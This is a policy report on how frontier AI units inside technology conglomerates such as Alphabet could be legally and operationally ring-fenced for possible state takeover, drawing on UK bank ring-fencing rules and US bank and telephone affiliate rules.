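# Ring-fencing frontier AI units inside technology conglomerates

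## What a ring-fence would have to achieve, and where AI units sit today

Several of the most capable AI models come from units inside companies whose main businesses lie elsewhere. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, which also runs Google Search, Gmail, YouTube, Android and a large cloud-computing business. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, launches rockets and operates a satellite network. A government may want control of such a unit, perhaps because it judges a model too dangerous to leave under private control or because its armed forces have come to depend on one. If nobody has defined the unit's boundaries beforehand, the government can take the whole group and end up running a search engine or a satellite network it didn't want, or it can take parts of the group without knowing whether those parts or the rest of the group will still work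 after the split.

One possible answer is a ring-fence, a set of rules that keeps one part of a corporate group legally, financially and operationally separate from the rest while common ownership continues. The United Kingdom already imposes one on its large retail banks. A ring-fence around an AI unit would fix the boundary in advance, so that a state could later take control of the unit and leave the rest of the group running. Until then, the owner would keep its shares and profits.

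### Groups, units and what they share

A group is a parent company and all the companies it controls. The AI unit is the part of a group that develops its most capable AI models, whether or not that part is a separate company.

A subsidiary is a legal person with its own shares, directors, contracts and debts. A state that acquires its shares acquires everything the subsidiary owns and is party to, and nothing more. An internal division is a group of people and a budget inside a larger company, with no shares to acquire. A state that wants it must first list the assets, contracts and employees that make it up, and the parent will know far more than the state about what belongs on that list.

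Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it. A parent can therefore hand over the weights and still keep a copy. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres, networks and power that train and run models, can't be duplicated this way, because a chip serving the unit can't serve the parent's customers at the same time.

Groups also rely on shared services, meaning the computing, staff, legal, security and other support that several of their companies use. Some groups put these into a service company, whose only business is to supply the others. When a group sells one of its businesses, the seller usually signs a transitional services agreement, a contract to keep supplying such services for a fixed period while the buyer builds or finds its own. The price should follow arm's-length terms, which are those that two unrelated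 companies would agree to, but the group may never have worked out what those terms would be.

### Forms of takeover

In a takeover, a state gains legal power to direct the AI unit. It can acquire enough shares to appoint the board. It can compel a transfer, using a statute or an order to move shares or specified assets to a public body, usually with compensation. Or it can appoint a manager who exercises the directors' powers while the existing owners keep their shares. A minority shareholding is not a takeover, because it gives the government votes but not control. Nor is an order to delay one release or to serve one military customer first, because the owner still decides everything else.

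Governments may be more likely to use those lesser powers than to take permanent ownership. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the extreme end of a continuum and argues that the main contest is over who has custody of a model, who authorises its release and who may use it. The essay predicts that the United States will begin with reporting duties and evaluations, move on to conditions on training runs and deployments, and then to direct capacity and classified development. Outright nationalisation would follow only if those measures failed or a crisis came. This is one analyst's forecast, but it bears on the design of a ring-fence, because a boundary that works only for a permanent transfer of ownership would be of little use to a government that wants to put in a manager for six months and then leave.

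### The separability test

Whether a boundary would hold depends on daily operations as much as on company law. The rest of the report applies one test throughout, the separability test, which has two parts:

- Can the unit run without the parent's consent?
- Can the parent's other businesses run without the unit?

A ring-fence succeeds only if the answer to both is yes.

Every AI developer buys things from others, and a separated unit could keep buying from its old parent for years, but it must not depend on the parent's consent. Separation fails if the parent can lawfully refuse, reprice or slow down what it supplies. A unit fails this test if an executive can reassign its chips by email. It may pass if it has the same chips under a contract that a court or regulator would enforce against the parent, provided that its own engineers can keep the systems working without help from the parent's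 engineers.

The question about the parent's other businesses is meant to protect the people who use them. Suppose the parent's search engine sends a fifth of its queries to the unit's model. After a takeover, the search engine could keep running if it had its own copy of the weights and the right to use them, or if it could send those queries to another supplier or answer them as it did before it used the model. Otherwise, the state would have taken part of the search engine as well. Leaving the parent a working copy is easy, but it would defeat the purpose of a takeover if the government acted because it thought the model was dangerous.

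### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Alphabet is the best-documented case. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, for around $650 million in 2014, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. Google merged it with Google Brain, its US-based research team, in 2023, after DeepMind had tried and failed to gain more independence. The name Google DeepMind now refers to a registered company, an item in Alphabet's accounts and a management unit, each with different boundaries.

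The registered company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is listed as an active private company in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, and according to DeepMind's *Published reports* (2026) it was still paying suppliers in the first half of 2026. A British government could in principle take its shares, but might not get much with them. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 reports turnover of £1,325 million, all from research and development for other Alphabet companies, which employ its entire workforce. Google LLC, an intermediate parent, has promised financial support for at least twelve months so that the company can pay its creditors. The company has tangible fixed assets of £176,000. Its current assets, about £686 million, are all money owed to it, and it has no cash. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in the year,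 an average draw of less than one megawatt, which suggests offices rather than a cluster that trains frontier models.

The accounts do not show who owns the weights, because the company expenses its research costs in the year it incurs them. A model it had developed would not appear on the balance sheet even if the company owned it. The directors state that the 2023 merger with Google Brain, which created today's AI unit, "had no impact on the operations of the company", so Google built the unit without needing to change the legal entity of the same name.

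In its accounts, Alphabet draws the line elsewhere, between research on frontier models and its business segments. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it must file with the US securities regulator, divides Google into two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud, and puts Alphabet's smaller ventures under Other Bets. Alphabet has centralised its frontier research and reports it separately under "Alphabet-level activities", formerly called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated", according to its *FAQs and General Information*. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* lists staff pay and the use of technical infrastructure for developing general AI models among the costs under this heading. Alphabet does not charge these costs to the segments.

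Alphabet evidently tracks the cost of model development well enough to report it apart from Search and Cloud, which gives a ring-fence designer a starting point for drawing a boundary. But its published profits for Search and Cloud exclude that cost, so they do not reflect any price for what the AI unit supplies. The UK company does charge a fee with a margin, but that fee is for research work and does not show what Search should pay for the right to run Gemini. A regulator that insisted on arm's-length terms would have to work them out almost from scratch.

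The management unit is what most people mean by Google DeepMind, and Alphabet rearranged it on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages to staff from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run the laboratory. Hassabis gave up daily operations and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He also remains Google's chief AI architect. Both men at the top of the unit therefore hold a second post in the wider group, and whoever took over the unit would have to decide which of their jobs came with it.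 The Gemini app raises a similar difficulty because its team reports to Kavukcuoglu, but Alphabet lists the app among the products of Google Services.

People inside and outside the company disagree about how much the change mattered. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers thought that losing its own chief executive meant DeepMind was being partly absorbed into Google, at a time when several well-known researchers were leaving. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

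Google's assurance would not help much with the separability test, even though it may well be true. Research autonomy is freedom to choose what to work on. It doesn't give the unit control over its chips, payroll or contracts, and the parent can withdraw it. One of the engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". This is only one person's account, but it describes the kind of discretion the test is meant to detect.

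The arrangement was still in place at the end of November 2026, when Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reported on an interview with Kavukcuoglu as head of the unit. Morris adds in an Arabic version of the interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, that Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View in 2025 to be nearer the group's leadership.

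Alphabet designs its own AI chips and describes a single technical infrastructure that powers Search and YouTube, supports Google Cloud's customers and enables research and model development. The AI unit currently could not run without the parent's consent. Whether the parent could run without the unit is harder to judge. All fifteen of the group's products with more than half a billion users now use Gemini models, and seven of those have two billion users, but the products depend on the models to different degrees. AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Search, cannot work without a model of some kind. Gmail delivered messages for years before Gemini existed and could presumably do so again with some features missing. Outsiders cannot tell from the public filings which products would stop working and which would only get worse, and a regulator would need to know this before drawing any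 line.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX

The other conglomerates have disclosed less information relevant to separation. The following account is based on their announcements between 2024 and early 2026. Reporting lines in these companies change quickly, so a drafter should confirm each one against current filings.

Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 under Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, inside the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Microsoft put its consumer AI work into a division called Microsoft AI in March 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, who would report to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Amazon went further towards integration in December 2025, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the teams that build its largest models into one organisation with its chip designers, under Peter DeSantis. This may make the models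 easier to take over, because the chip expertise would come with them, but Amazon's cloud customers also use those chips. All three companies announced these units as internal organisations, with no shares for a state to acquire.

SpaceX is different because it acquired xAI, in February 2026, as an operating business with its own contracts, staff and data centres. xAI had combined with the social network X a year earlier. An acquired company often remains a separate legal entity for some time, and if xAI has done so and still holds its assets, a takeover would have a definite target. The longer xAI is integrated with the rocket and satellite business, the less reliably that entity indicates where the work happens.

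### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of conglomerates. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company, but the foundation has no search engine or satellite network to keep running, so the question about the parent's other businesses largely doesn't arise. The question about consent still does, but it applies to a cloud supplier instead of a parent, because a state that took over either company would acquire a business that relies on other companies' data centres.

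A 2026 episode gave some idea of the leverage this creates. According to press reports summarised in The Cairo Review, Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the government then temporarily restricted access to the model. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The essay concludes that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, a broad conclusion to draw from one disputed and partly classified case. Despite their providers' leverage, these two companies are already closer to separation than any conglomerate's unit, because they buy compute from outside firms under written contracts that set a price. A ring-fence inside Alphabet would have to bring Google DeepMind at least to that point.

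### What governments do at present

Current policy mostly gives governments information about models and some influence over their release. In the United States, as The Cairo Review describes, a 2023 executive order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. A 2026 order did not introduce licensing, but it created a voluntary process for developers to give the government thirty days' access to a model before release. The government also exerts pressure as a customer. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, Nolan reports, while the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. China has stronger powers to compel developers, including cybersecurity reviews, model registration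 and the allocation of compute, and The Cairo Review argues that it therefore has less need to seize a laboratory outright.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor with real access might in time produce the inventory of shared systems that a ring-fence needs, but the commitments do not oblige a company to move its AI unit into a separate entity or give the government power to direct one.

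No known law ring-fences an AI unit from its parent. This is a working assumption, not based on a survey of every jurisdiction, so an official should check national law before relying on it. If it holds, drafters have to start from rules in other industries, and British banking offers the fullest model.

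## How the UK separates retail banks from investment banks

A universal bank takes deposits from households and also trades in financial markets, so trading losses can put ordinary customers' accounts at risk. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, the Independent Commission on Banking, under Sir John Vickers, considered how to reform such banks in Britain. Its final report, in September 2011, recommended a ring-fence around certain core banking activities to shield them from risks elsewhere in the financial system that are unrelated to retail banking. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes most of the detailed ring-fencing rules. Its *CP10/26* (2026), which gives this history, proposes loosening the rules that followed the report.

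The commission recommended a ring-fence rather than a break-up, which would have forced each group to sell either its retail bank or its investment bank. Under a ring-fence, the same shareholders keep both, and the law governs how the two deal with each other. Most of the rules below exist because companies with the same owner, unlike separately owned ones, might not negotiate prices or write contracts with each other unless required to.

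HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), the finance ministry's review of the regime, says separation is meant to make retail banks simpler, so that supervisors can see their risks more easily, and to give the authorities a better chance of keeping depositors' accounts open if the group gets into trouble. In a July 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), a peer recalled that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted to curtail the implicit government guarantee. This guarantee is the expectation that the state will use public money to rescue a large bank, which encourages the bank to take more risk.

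Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act in 2013, and the Treasury set much of the detail in two orders in 2014. The regime took full effect on 1 January 2019, more than seven years after the Vickers report. On the same timetable, a ring-fence proposed today would take effect in the 2030s.

### Which banks and which activities

The ring-fencing rules originally covered banks with more than £25 billion of core deposits, meaning deposits from individuals and small businesses. The government raised the threshold to £35 billion in February 2025. A bank above the threshold is exempt if its trading assets are less than 10% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. Members of the largest international banking groups can't use this exemption. Five groups currently have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, NatWest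 and Santander. The Treasury plans to review the threshold every three years, starting in 2028.

The 2013 Act defines the core activity narrowly, as accepting deposits, and links three core services to it: payments into a deposit account, withdrawals or payments from it, and overdrafts. A group above the threshold must put its core activity into a ring-fenced bank.

The Act also bars ring-fenced banks from "excluded" activities, which include dealing in investments as principal (trading on the bank's own account). *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), a consultation the Treasury published in July under the same title as its review, describes the current exceptions. A ring-fenced bank may sell its customers simple derivatives, such as a contract that fixes an exchange rate in advance, if it can value them from observable market data. It may also use derivatives to manage its own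 risks. The net market risk from customer transactions and the bank's hedges against them must stay below 0.5% of the bank's own funds.

The rules restrict who a ring-fenced bank can deal with as well as which products it can offer. It may not lend to most other financial institutions or hold other exposures to them, because it could then lose money in markets where it is not allowed to trade. It may lend to small businesses and infrastructure projects. But a growing company that needs a more complicated product has to get it from the group's non-ring-fenced bank or another provider, so a single customer's business can be split between two banks.

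### Money across the fence

A ring-fenced bank is a separate legal entity from the group's investment bank. The two may still do business, but the ring-fenced bank must deal with other group companies on arm's-length terms and manage those transactions as carefully as it would transactions with outsiders. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives three reasons for these requirements. Proper pricing makes it harder for the group to shift value out of the ring-fenced bank. Ordinary commercial terms make it easier to replace a group company with an outside supplier. They also make the ring-fenced bank's own financial position easier to see.

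Groups have a strong incentive to move deposits across the ring-fence, because deposits are a cheap way to fund lending. The Treasury cites research that found that, between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding (money from financial markets). For example, replacing £10 billion of wholesale funding with deposits would save £70 million a year.

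During the 2026 review, some banks asked for permission to share funding across the ring-fence without holding capital against the risk. They pointed out that smaller banks outside the regime can already use deposits to fund investment banking. Some also offered evidence that their ring-fenced banks held surplus cash that the rest of the group could use more productively, and several said the investment bank would benefit from cheap funding when markets were volatile. Other banks worried that the change would weaken depositors' confidence in the ring-fence. The government rejected the proposal, saying it would make the two sides more financially dependent on each other and make core services harder to continue if one of them failed.

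Two further rules limit the spread of losses within a group. The Bank of England requires important subsidiaries, including ring-fenced banks, to hold resources that can absorb losses and rebuild their capital if they fail. They must hold between 75% and 90% of what they would need if they stood alone. The law also bars a ring-fenced bank from becoming liable for pension obligations that arise elsewhere in the group.

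### The shared services rules

A bank with plenty of capital can still stop working if its computers belong to a sister company that has failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore added three rules on operational independence (9.1 to 9.3), which it calls the shared services rules. Its *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) contains the full wording.

Under Rule 9.1, a ring-fenced bank that regularly needs a service or facility from a company in its group may get it only from a "permitted supplier", which can be another company inside the ring-fence or a dedicated service company. The rule also covers indirect supply, so the investment bank cannot route a service through an intermediary. A companion rule applies the same restriction to the ring-fenced bank's subsidiaries.

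If a group's investment bank owns the data centre that holds the retail bank's customer accounts, rule 9.1 requires the group to change this arrangement. The group can transfer the data centre to a service company that supplies both banks, or build a second data centre inside the ring-fence. The retail bank can also use an outside firm, because rule 9.1 applies only to suppliers within the group. A service company lets the two banks keep sharing one data centre, and it has no trading book on which it could lose money.

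Under the regulator's guidance, the rule covers services such as data processing, property management, information technology, data centres and back-office work. Financial transactions, such as a derivative contract between the two banks, fall under other rules. The rule has one built-in exception, for a group company that gives the ring-fenced bank access to a payment system, a securities depository or a clearing house. The regulator has also modified the rule for particular banks to let them receive back-office support for overseas offices, help with quantitative research, and technology and data that support trading.

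Rule 9.1 has no minimum level of importance, so it applies to a junior lawyer regularly on loan from the investment bank just as it does to the data centre. Banks have complained about this. They also told the regulator that they could not share corporate sales staff or market risk specialists, even though the ring-fenced bank may need those specialists for its own hedging.

Rule 9.2 covers contracts for services that the ring-fenced bank needs for its core activity, whether the supplier is an outside firm or a group company. The contract must not let the supplier end, suspend or materially change the service because of something another group company does or fails to do, or because that company's finances deteriorate. For example, if a software firm serves both banks and the investment bank owes it money, the contract cannot let the firm cut off the retail bank because of that debt.

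To comply, a bank has to check its contracts clause by clause. The guidance tells banks to look for rights of set-off, which let a supplier deduct one group company's debts from what it owes another, and for security interests over assets. It also mentions netting arrangements and clauses that allow a supplier to withdraw after a "material adverse event". Any of these could let trouble in one company spread to another, even if the contract doesn't explicitly mention a sister company's failure.

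Rule 9.3 allows for chains of suppliers. A service company may rely on a second company, and if the second runs short of money, the first may be unable to deliver. The ring-fenced bank may accept that risk if it takes all reasonable steps to reduce it and the first company promises to use its best efforts to limit the disruption.

All three rules protect the ring-fenced bank from the rest of the group. They don't ensure that the investment bank could keep operating without the ring-fenced bank's services, so they address only one part of the separability test, whether the unit can run without its parent. A drafter who copied them for an AI unit would also need rules for the products that depend on its models.

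### The operational continuity rules

Banks must also comply with the Operational Continuity in Resolution requirements, which apply to banks outside the ring-fencing regime as well. In a resolution, the Bank of England takes charge of a failing bank and tries to keep its essential functions going. The rules let companies in a group share services freely, provided the services would continue through a failure, resolution or restructuring.

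A bank starts by mapping its critical services. A service is critical if it is essential to a function on which the UK economy or financial stability depends, or to a business line that brings in a material share of the bank's revenue. The detailed requirements may not apply to other services, such as some property management, although rule 9.1 would cover them.

The bank must make its contracts for critical services "resolution resilient". A supplier may not terminate, suspend or materially alter the agreement because the bank or another group company is in financial difficulty or has entered resolution. During resolution or restructuring, the bank is entitled to the service for as long as it pays.

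A contract is of little use if the supplier runs out of money, so group companies that provide critical services must have access to liquidity equal to at least one sixth of their annual overheads, or two months' worth. They could then keep paying their staff and suppliers for a time if their customers in the group stopped paying them.

Finally, the bank must show that it can make transitional arrangements. These may move a critical service to another provider, or keep the existing provider in place while the authorities separate parts of the group. They resemble the transitional services agreements used in ordinary sales, except that the bank must prepare for them before anyone knows whether there will be a sale or who would buy.

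The Bank of England checks these preparations through its regular resolution planning and testing, and it can order a bank to remove an obstacle to resolution while the bank is still healthy. Other rules require banks to map their important business services and test how they would cope with disruption. Banks that outsource important services within their group should also make and test plans for leaving the supplier under stress.

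The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) regards the protections in rule 9.2 and the operational continuity rules as substantially similar, but their triggers differ. Rule 9.2 protects the ring-fenced bank against any act or omission by another group company, as well as against financial trouble. The matching operational continuity rule, as the PRA describes it, covers financial deterioration and resolution. A healthy group seldom has a reason to cut off its own retail bank, so the difference may not matter much in banking. It would matter if a state took an AI unit from a solvent parent that objected.

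### What separation costs

Estimates of the cost of ring-fencing are rough, and they cover running costs but not the original expense of setting up the ring-fenced banks. In 2013 the Treasury used data from the banks to estimate that ring-fencing would cost them a total of £400 million to £1.2 billion a year to operate, which the Prudential Regulation Authority converts to about £560 million to £1.7 billion at today's prices. In 2022 an independent panel under Sir Keith Skeoch collected newer data and estimated the cost at £0.5 billion, or about £570 million today. That is roughly 2% of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses in 2025, which were £24.7 billion.

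In the July 2026 Lords debate, the Conservative speaker cited a much higher figure, saying that Skeoch's panel had put the annual cost at around £1.5 billion. The speaker said this included the higher cost of capital and lending outside the ring-fence, where a group cannot use its retail deposits for funding. The regulator's figure covers only operational costs, which may explain much of the difference. Anyone who quotes a single cost for ring-fencing should say which of these costs it includes.

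The largest single source of operational cost is the structural separation itself. The regulator estimates that rules on dealings within the group account for 10% to 20% of the total, and that the shared services rules make up half of that share, which is 5% to 10% of the total. Based on the Treasury's old range at today's prices, removing the shared services rules would save £28 million to £170 million a year. The Skeoch estimate suggests that the true figure is near the bottom of that range.

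The saving would be between 0.1% and 0.7% of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses. The regulator acknowledges that it had little information. Banks described the costs in general terms but supplied no figures, and the estimate leaves out the cost of reorganising a bank's services. Groups that run duplicate IT and personnel departments on each side of the fence have more to gain than those that have already moved most of their support into service companies.

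### The reviews and the proposed loosening

The 2013 legislation required an independent review soon after the regime began, which Skeoch's panel carried out. According to the Treasury, the panel found in March 2022 that ring-fencing had made the large retail banks more resilient and had given supervisors a clearer view of them. It recommended keeping the regime but thought the rules too rigid, because so many were in legislation and there was little scope to adapt them to individual banks. In the longer term, it wanted the government to align ring-fencing with the resolution regime, which had developed considerably since 2011.

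The government began with secondary legislation in February 2025, which raised the deposit threshold, exempted banks that do little trading, and made it easier for ring-fenced banks to finance trade and small companies. The government's May 2026 review goes further. It wants to move much of the detail from legislation into the regulator's rulebook, because even a small amendment currently takes up ministers' and Parliament's time.

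The main new concession is a growth allowance, which would let ring-fenced banks do a limited amount of business that the regime otherwise forbids. The limit would be 10% of a bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk, which are its loans and other assets adjusted so that riskier ones count for more. The Treasury's July consultation proposes to include the new business in that total. For example, a bank with £180 billion of such assets from its existing business could add up to £20 billion of otherwise forbidden business, a tenth of the new £200 billion total, provided that the new business carried only credit risk. The bank would calculate the limit from three-year averages, so that a short-term change in its size did not suddenly alter it.

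The Treasury thinks the allowance could unlock up to £80 billion of finance for businesses and infrastructure. Banks that use it would have to disclose which sectors they support. The consultation closed on 8 September 2026, and the Treasury plans to put the final legislation before Parliament in 2027.

In July 2026 the regulator proposed to delete rules 9.1, 9.2 and 9.3. It argues that the operational continuity rules have matured since 2019 and now protect the services that matter, while the shared services rules still cost as much as they did at the start. Banks approaching the deposit threshold would also benefit, since they could grow past it without reorganising their services first. The arm's-length rules, the separate legal entities and the limits on funding across the ring-fence would stay.

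The regulator expects ring-fenced banks to depend more on the rest of their groups as a result. It accepts that the operational continuity rules leave some risk, because the contracts might prove unenforceable in extreme circumstances, but it believes the Bank of England can manage that risk through resolution planning. It bases this judgement on the wording of the rules and the Bank's testing programme, and cites no case in which a ring-fenced group failed and the contracts held. Since the likely savings are small, the case for deletion depends heavily on that judgement.

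The proposal also replaces a structural rule with one that relies on paperwork and supervision. A supervisor can check compliance with rule 9.1 largely by looking at which company provides a service. Checking compliance with the operational continuity rules requires reading contracts, examining service maps and testing whether the plans would work. The Bank of England already has a programme for this at the major banks, but a government that borrowed the looser model for AI would have to build one.

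In the Lords debate, the Conservative opposition moved an amendment to repeal ring-fencing and said that a future Conservative government would do so. Its speaker argued that resolution planning and stronger capital requirements had superseded ring-fencing, and that other major financial centres manage without anything similar. The speaker also cited a finding by Skeoch's panel that the resolution regime, not ring-fencing, had reduced the implicit government guarantee. Another peer replied that the same panel had advised against abolition. The panel's finding and its advice can both be right, because a ring-fence may make a retail bank more resilient without changing investors' expectations of a rescue.

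The regulator's consultation closed on 14 October 2026. It appears not to have published a policy statement by the end of November, and it intends to settle the matter in 2027. Existing law requires the regulator to make rules that secure a ring-fenced bank's services. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would remove its duty to make separate ring-fencing rules where other requirements already achieve the same purpose. The Bill completed its report stage in the Lords on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026). MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November, according to *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026) by the defence and security think tank RUSI. The shared services rules remain in force until the regulator makes its final decision and amends the rulebook.

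## US rules that keep a subsidiary apart from its parent

US rules that separate a subsidiary from its parent are all narrower than the UK's bank ring-fence. They were written for different industries at different times, and each guards against a particular way a parent can use or harm a subsidiary. Together they cover money, staffing, board control and secrecy, though none was written with AI in mind. One set of measures, at a Texas electricity company, was in place when the company's parent went bankrupt.

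### Banks and their affiliates: sections 23A and 23B

Deposit insurance and other federal support let a US bank borrow cheaply, so its owner has the same reason as a British one to move money to the rest of the group. If another group company then fails, the bank's depositors and the public insurer may bear the loss. Congress responded in 1933 with section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act. According to a Federal Reserve memorandum (2021), the section is meant to prevent the misuse of a bank's resources through transactions that aren't at arm's length, and to limit how far a bank can pass its federal subsidy to its affiliates.

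The statute reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* defines an affiliate as a company that controls the bank or has the same controlling owner. A company has control if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it chooses most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds after a hearing that it exercises a controlling influence. Most of the bank's own subsidiaries count as part of the bank.

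Section 23A limits a bank's "covered transactions" with its affiliates, which include loans to an affiliate, guarantees of its debts, purchases of its assets or securities, and derivatives that leave the bank exposed to it. A bank's covered transactions with one affiliate may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus, and those with all affiliates together may not exceed 20%. *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (eCFR, 2002) sets out the Federal Reserve's detailed rules and defines capital stock and surplus as, roughly, the bank's regulatory capital plus any reserves for bad loans that the capital figure leaves out.

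A bank with $100 billion of capital and surplus, for example, may have up to $10 billion of covered transactions with any one affiliate and $20 billion with all of them combined. If it lends $10 billion to the group's securities dealer and $6 billion to its leasing company, it has only $4 billion left for all other affiliates combined, even though each has a separate limit of $10 billion. A commitment to lend counts in full from the day the bank signs it, whether or not the affiliate draws any money, so a $4 billion credit line to a third affiliate would bring the bank to the overall cap.

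The bank must also take security. For the $10 billion loan, the securities dealer would have to pledge $12 billion of corporate bonds or $13 billion of shares or property. It could instead pledge $10 billion of US government bonds, and a loan with that security doesn't count towards the caps. The bank can't accept securities that any affiliate has issued, since they might lose their value just when the borrower got into trouble. It also can't normally accept intangible assets, which would presumably include model weights if a legislature applied the same rule to AI companies.

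If the bank lends to an outsider who passes the money to an affiliate, section 23A also treats that as a loan to the affiliate. The bank may not buy bad loans from an affiliate either, unless it assessed the credit independently and committed to the purchase before the affiliate acquired them.

Section 23B requires the bank to get a price and other terms at least as favourable as those in comparable deals with outsiders. If there are no comparable deals, it must use the terms it would in good faith offer an outsider. A regulator might need that fallback to price Search's use of Gemini, because few outside customers, if any, buy a model on the same scale.

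Unlike section 23A, section 23B covers services. A bank that buys computing from a sister company must not pay more than the market price, but neither section limits how much computing it can buy. The bank could run entirely on the sister company's machines and still comply with both sections. The UK's shared services rules exist to prevent this dependence.

Regulators can also loosen the caps in an emergency. Regulation W still contains an exemption that ran from 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, to 30 October 2009. It let banks finance their affiliates' securities beyond the usual limits if the affiliates had been financing the same types of asset in a particular short-term lending market the week before. The bank had to revalue the transactions daily, and its top holding company normally had to guarantee them. Another exemption let banks buy certain short-term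 debt from affiliated money market funds. These waivers may well have helped the financial system, but they moved risk towards insured banks during a crisis. Today the Federal Reserve must give the deposit insurer 60 days to object before it exempts a transaction by regulation. An AI ring-fence would need similar rules on who may waive it and who may block a waiver.

A lending cap would currently do little for most AI units, because it limits what a subsidiary can lend to the rest of its group. DeepMind Technologies Limited, for example, has no cash and relies on its parent's promise of support. A cap would matter more for a unit with large revenues, particularly if the parent expected a takeover and tried to borrow the unit's money first. Drafters may find the cap's numerical form more useful than its subject matter, because an inspector can check a 20% limit with arithmetic, whereas a parent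 could dispute what counts as "excessive dependence".

### Telephone companies: section 272

Section 272 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, used separation to protect competitors and telephone subscribers from the Bell operating companies, the regional telephone companies that AT&T gave up in its 1984 break-up. These companies owned the local lines that rival long-distance carriers needed to reach their customers. A Bell company that entered the long-distance market could give rivals slower or worse connections. It could also pass some of the cost of its new business on to local subscribers, who had little choice of supplier.

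In a July notice in the Federal Register (1997), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said Congress was concerned about discrimination and cost-shifting. The FCC's implementing rules, in the January Federal Register (1997), likewise aimed to protect local subscribers from paying for the companies' expansion.

Under the U.S. Code's *Separate affiliate; safeguards*, a Bell company needed a separate affiliate to manufacture telephone equipment, to sell most long-distance services in its own region, or to provide certain information services across calling areas. The affiliate had to operate independently, keep its own books, and have its own officers, directors and employees. It couldn't borrow on terms that gave a lender a claim on the Bell company's assets. Transactions between the two had to be at arm's length, in writing and open to public inspection. An FCC rule (FindLaw, 2025) also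 barred the two companies from jointly owning switching and transmission equipment, or the land and buildings where it was located.

The two companies kept the same owner, and the affiliate could still use the local network. But the telephone company had to fill rivals' orders as quickly as its own and charge the affiliate at least as much for network access as it charged rivals. If it used the network for its own long-distance service, it had to record the same charge in its own accounts. It could provide the affiliate with other long-distance or local facilities and services if it offered them to every carrier on the same terms. Section 272 also permitted some joint selling. The affiliate could sell local telephone service if competitors could too, and the telephone company could sell the affiliate's long-distance service once the FCC had let it into that market.

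Every two years an independent auditor, paid by the company, checked compliance and reported to the FCC and the state regulators, who had to make the results public. The auditor and the regulators could see the affiliates' accounts as well as the telephone company's, so a group couldn't hide a transaction by recording it only in an affiliate's accounts. The FCC estimated that its January 1997 rules would create 121,629 hours of paperwork a year, about the work of 60 full-time employees.

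Congress gave most of these duties an expiry date. For manufacturing and long-distance service, they ended three years after the company received permission to sell long-distance calls. For information services, they ended in February 2000. The FCC could extend either period. An FCC order (2004) explains that the long-distance deadline ran separately in each state. Congress expected some Bell companies to receive permission before their local markets were fully competitive, and the affiliate was meant to limit abuse in the meantime. A temporary rule made sense because once customers and rivals had other networks to choose from, a Bell company would have less power to abuse, but separation would cost as much as before.

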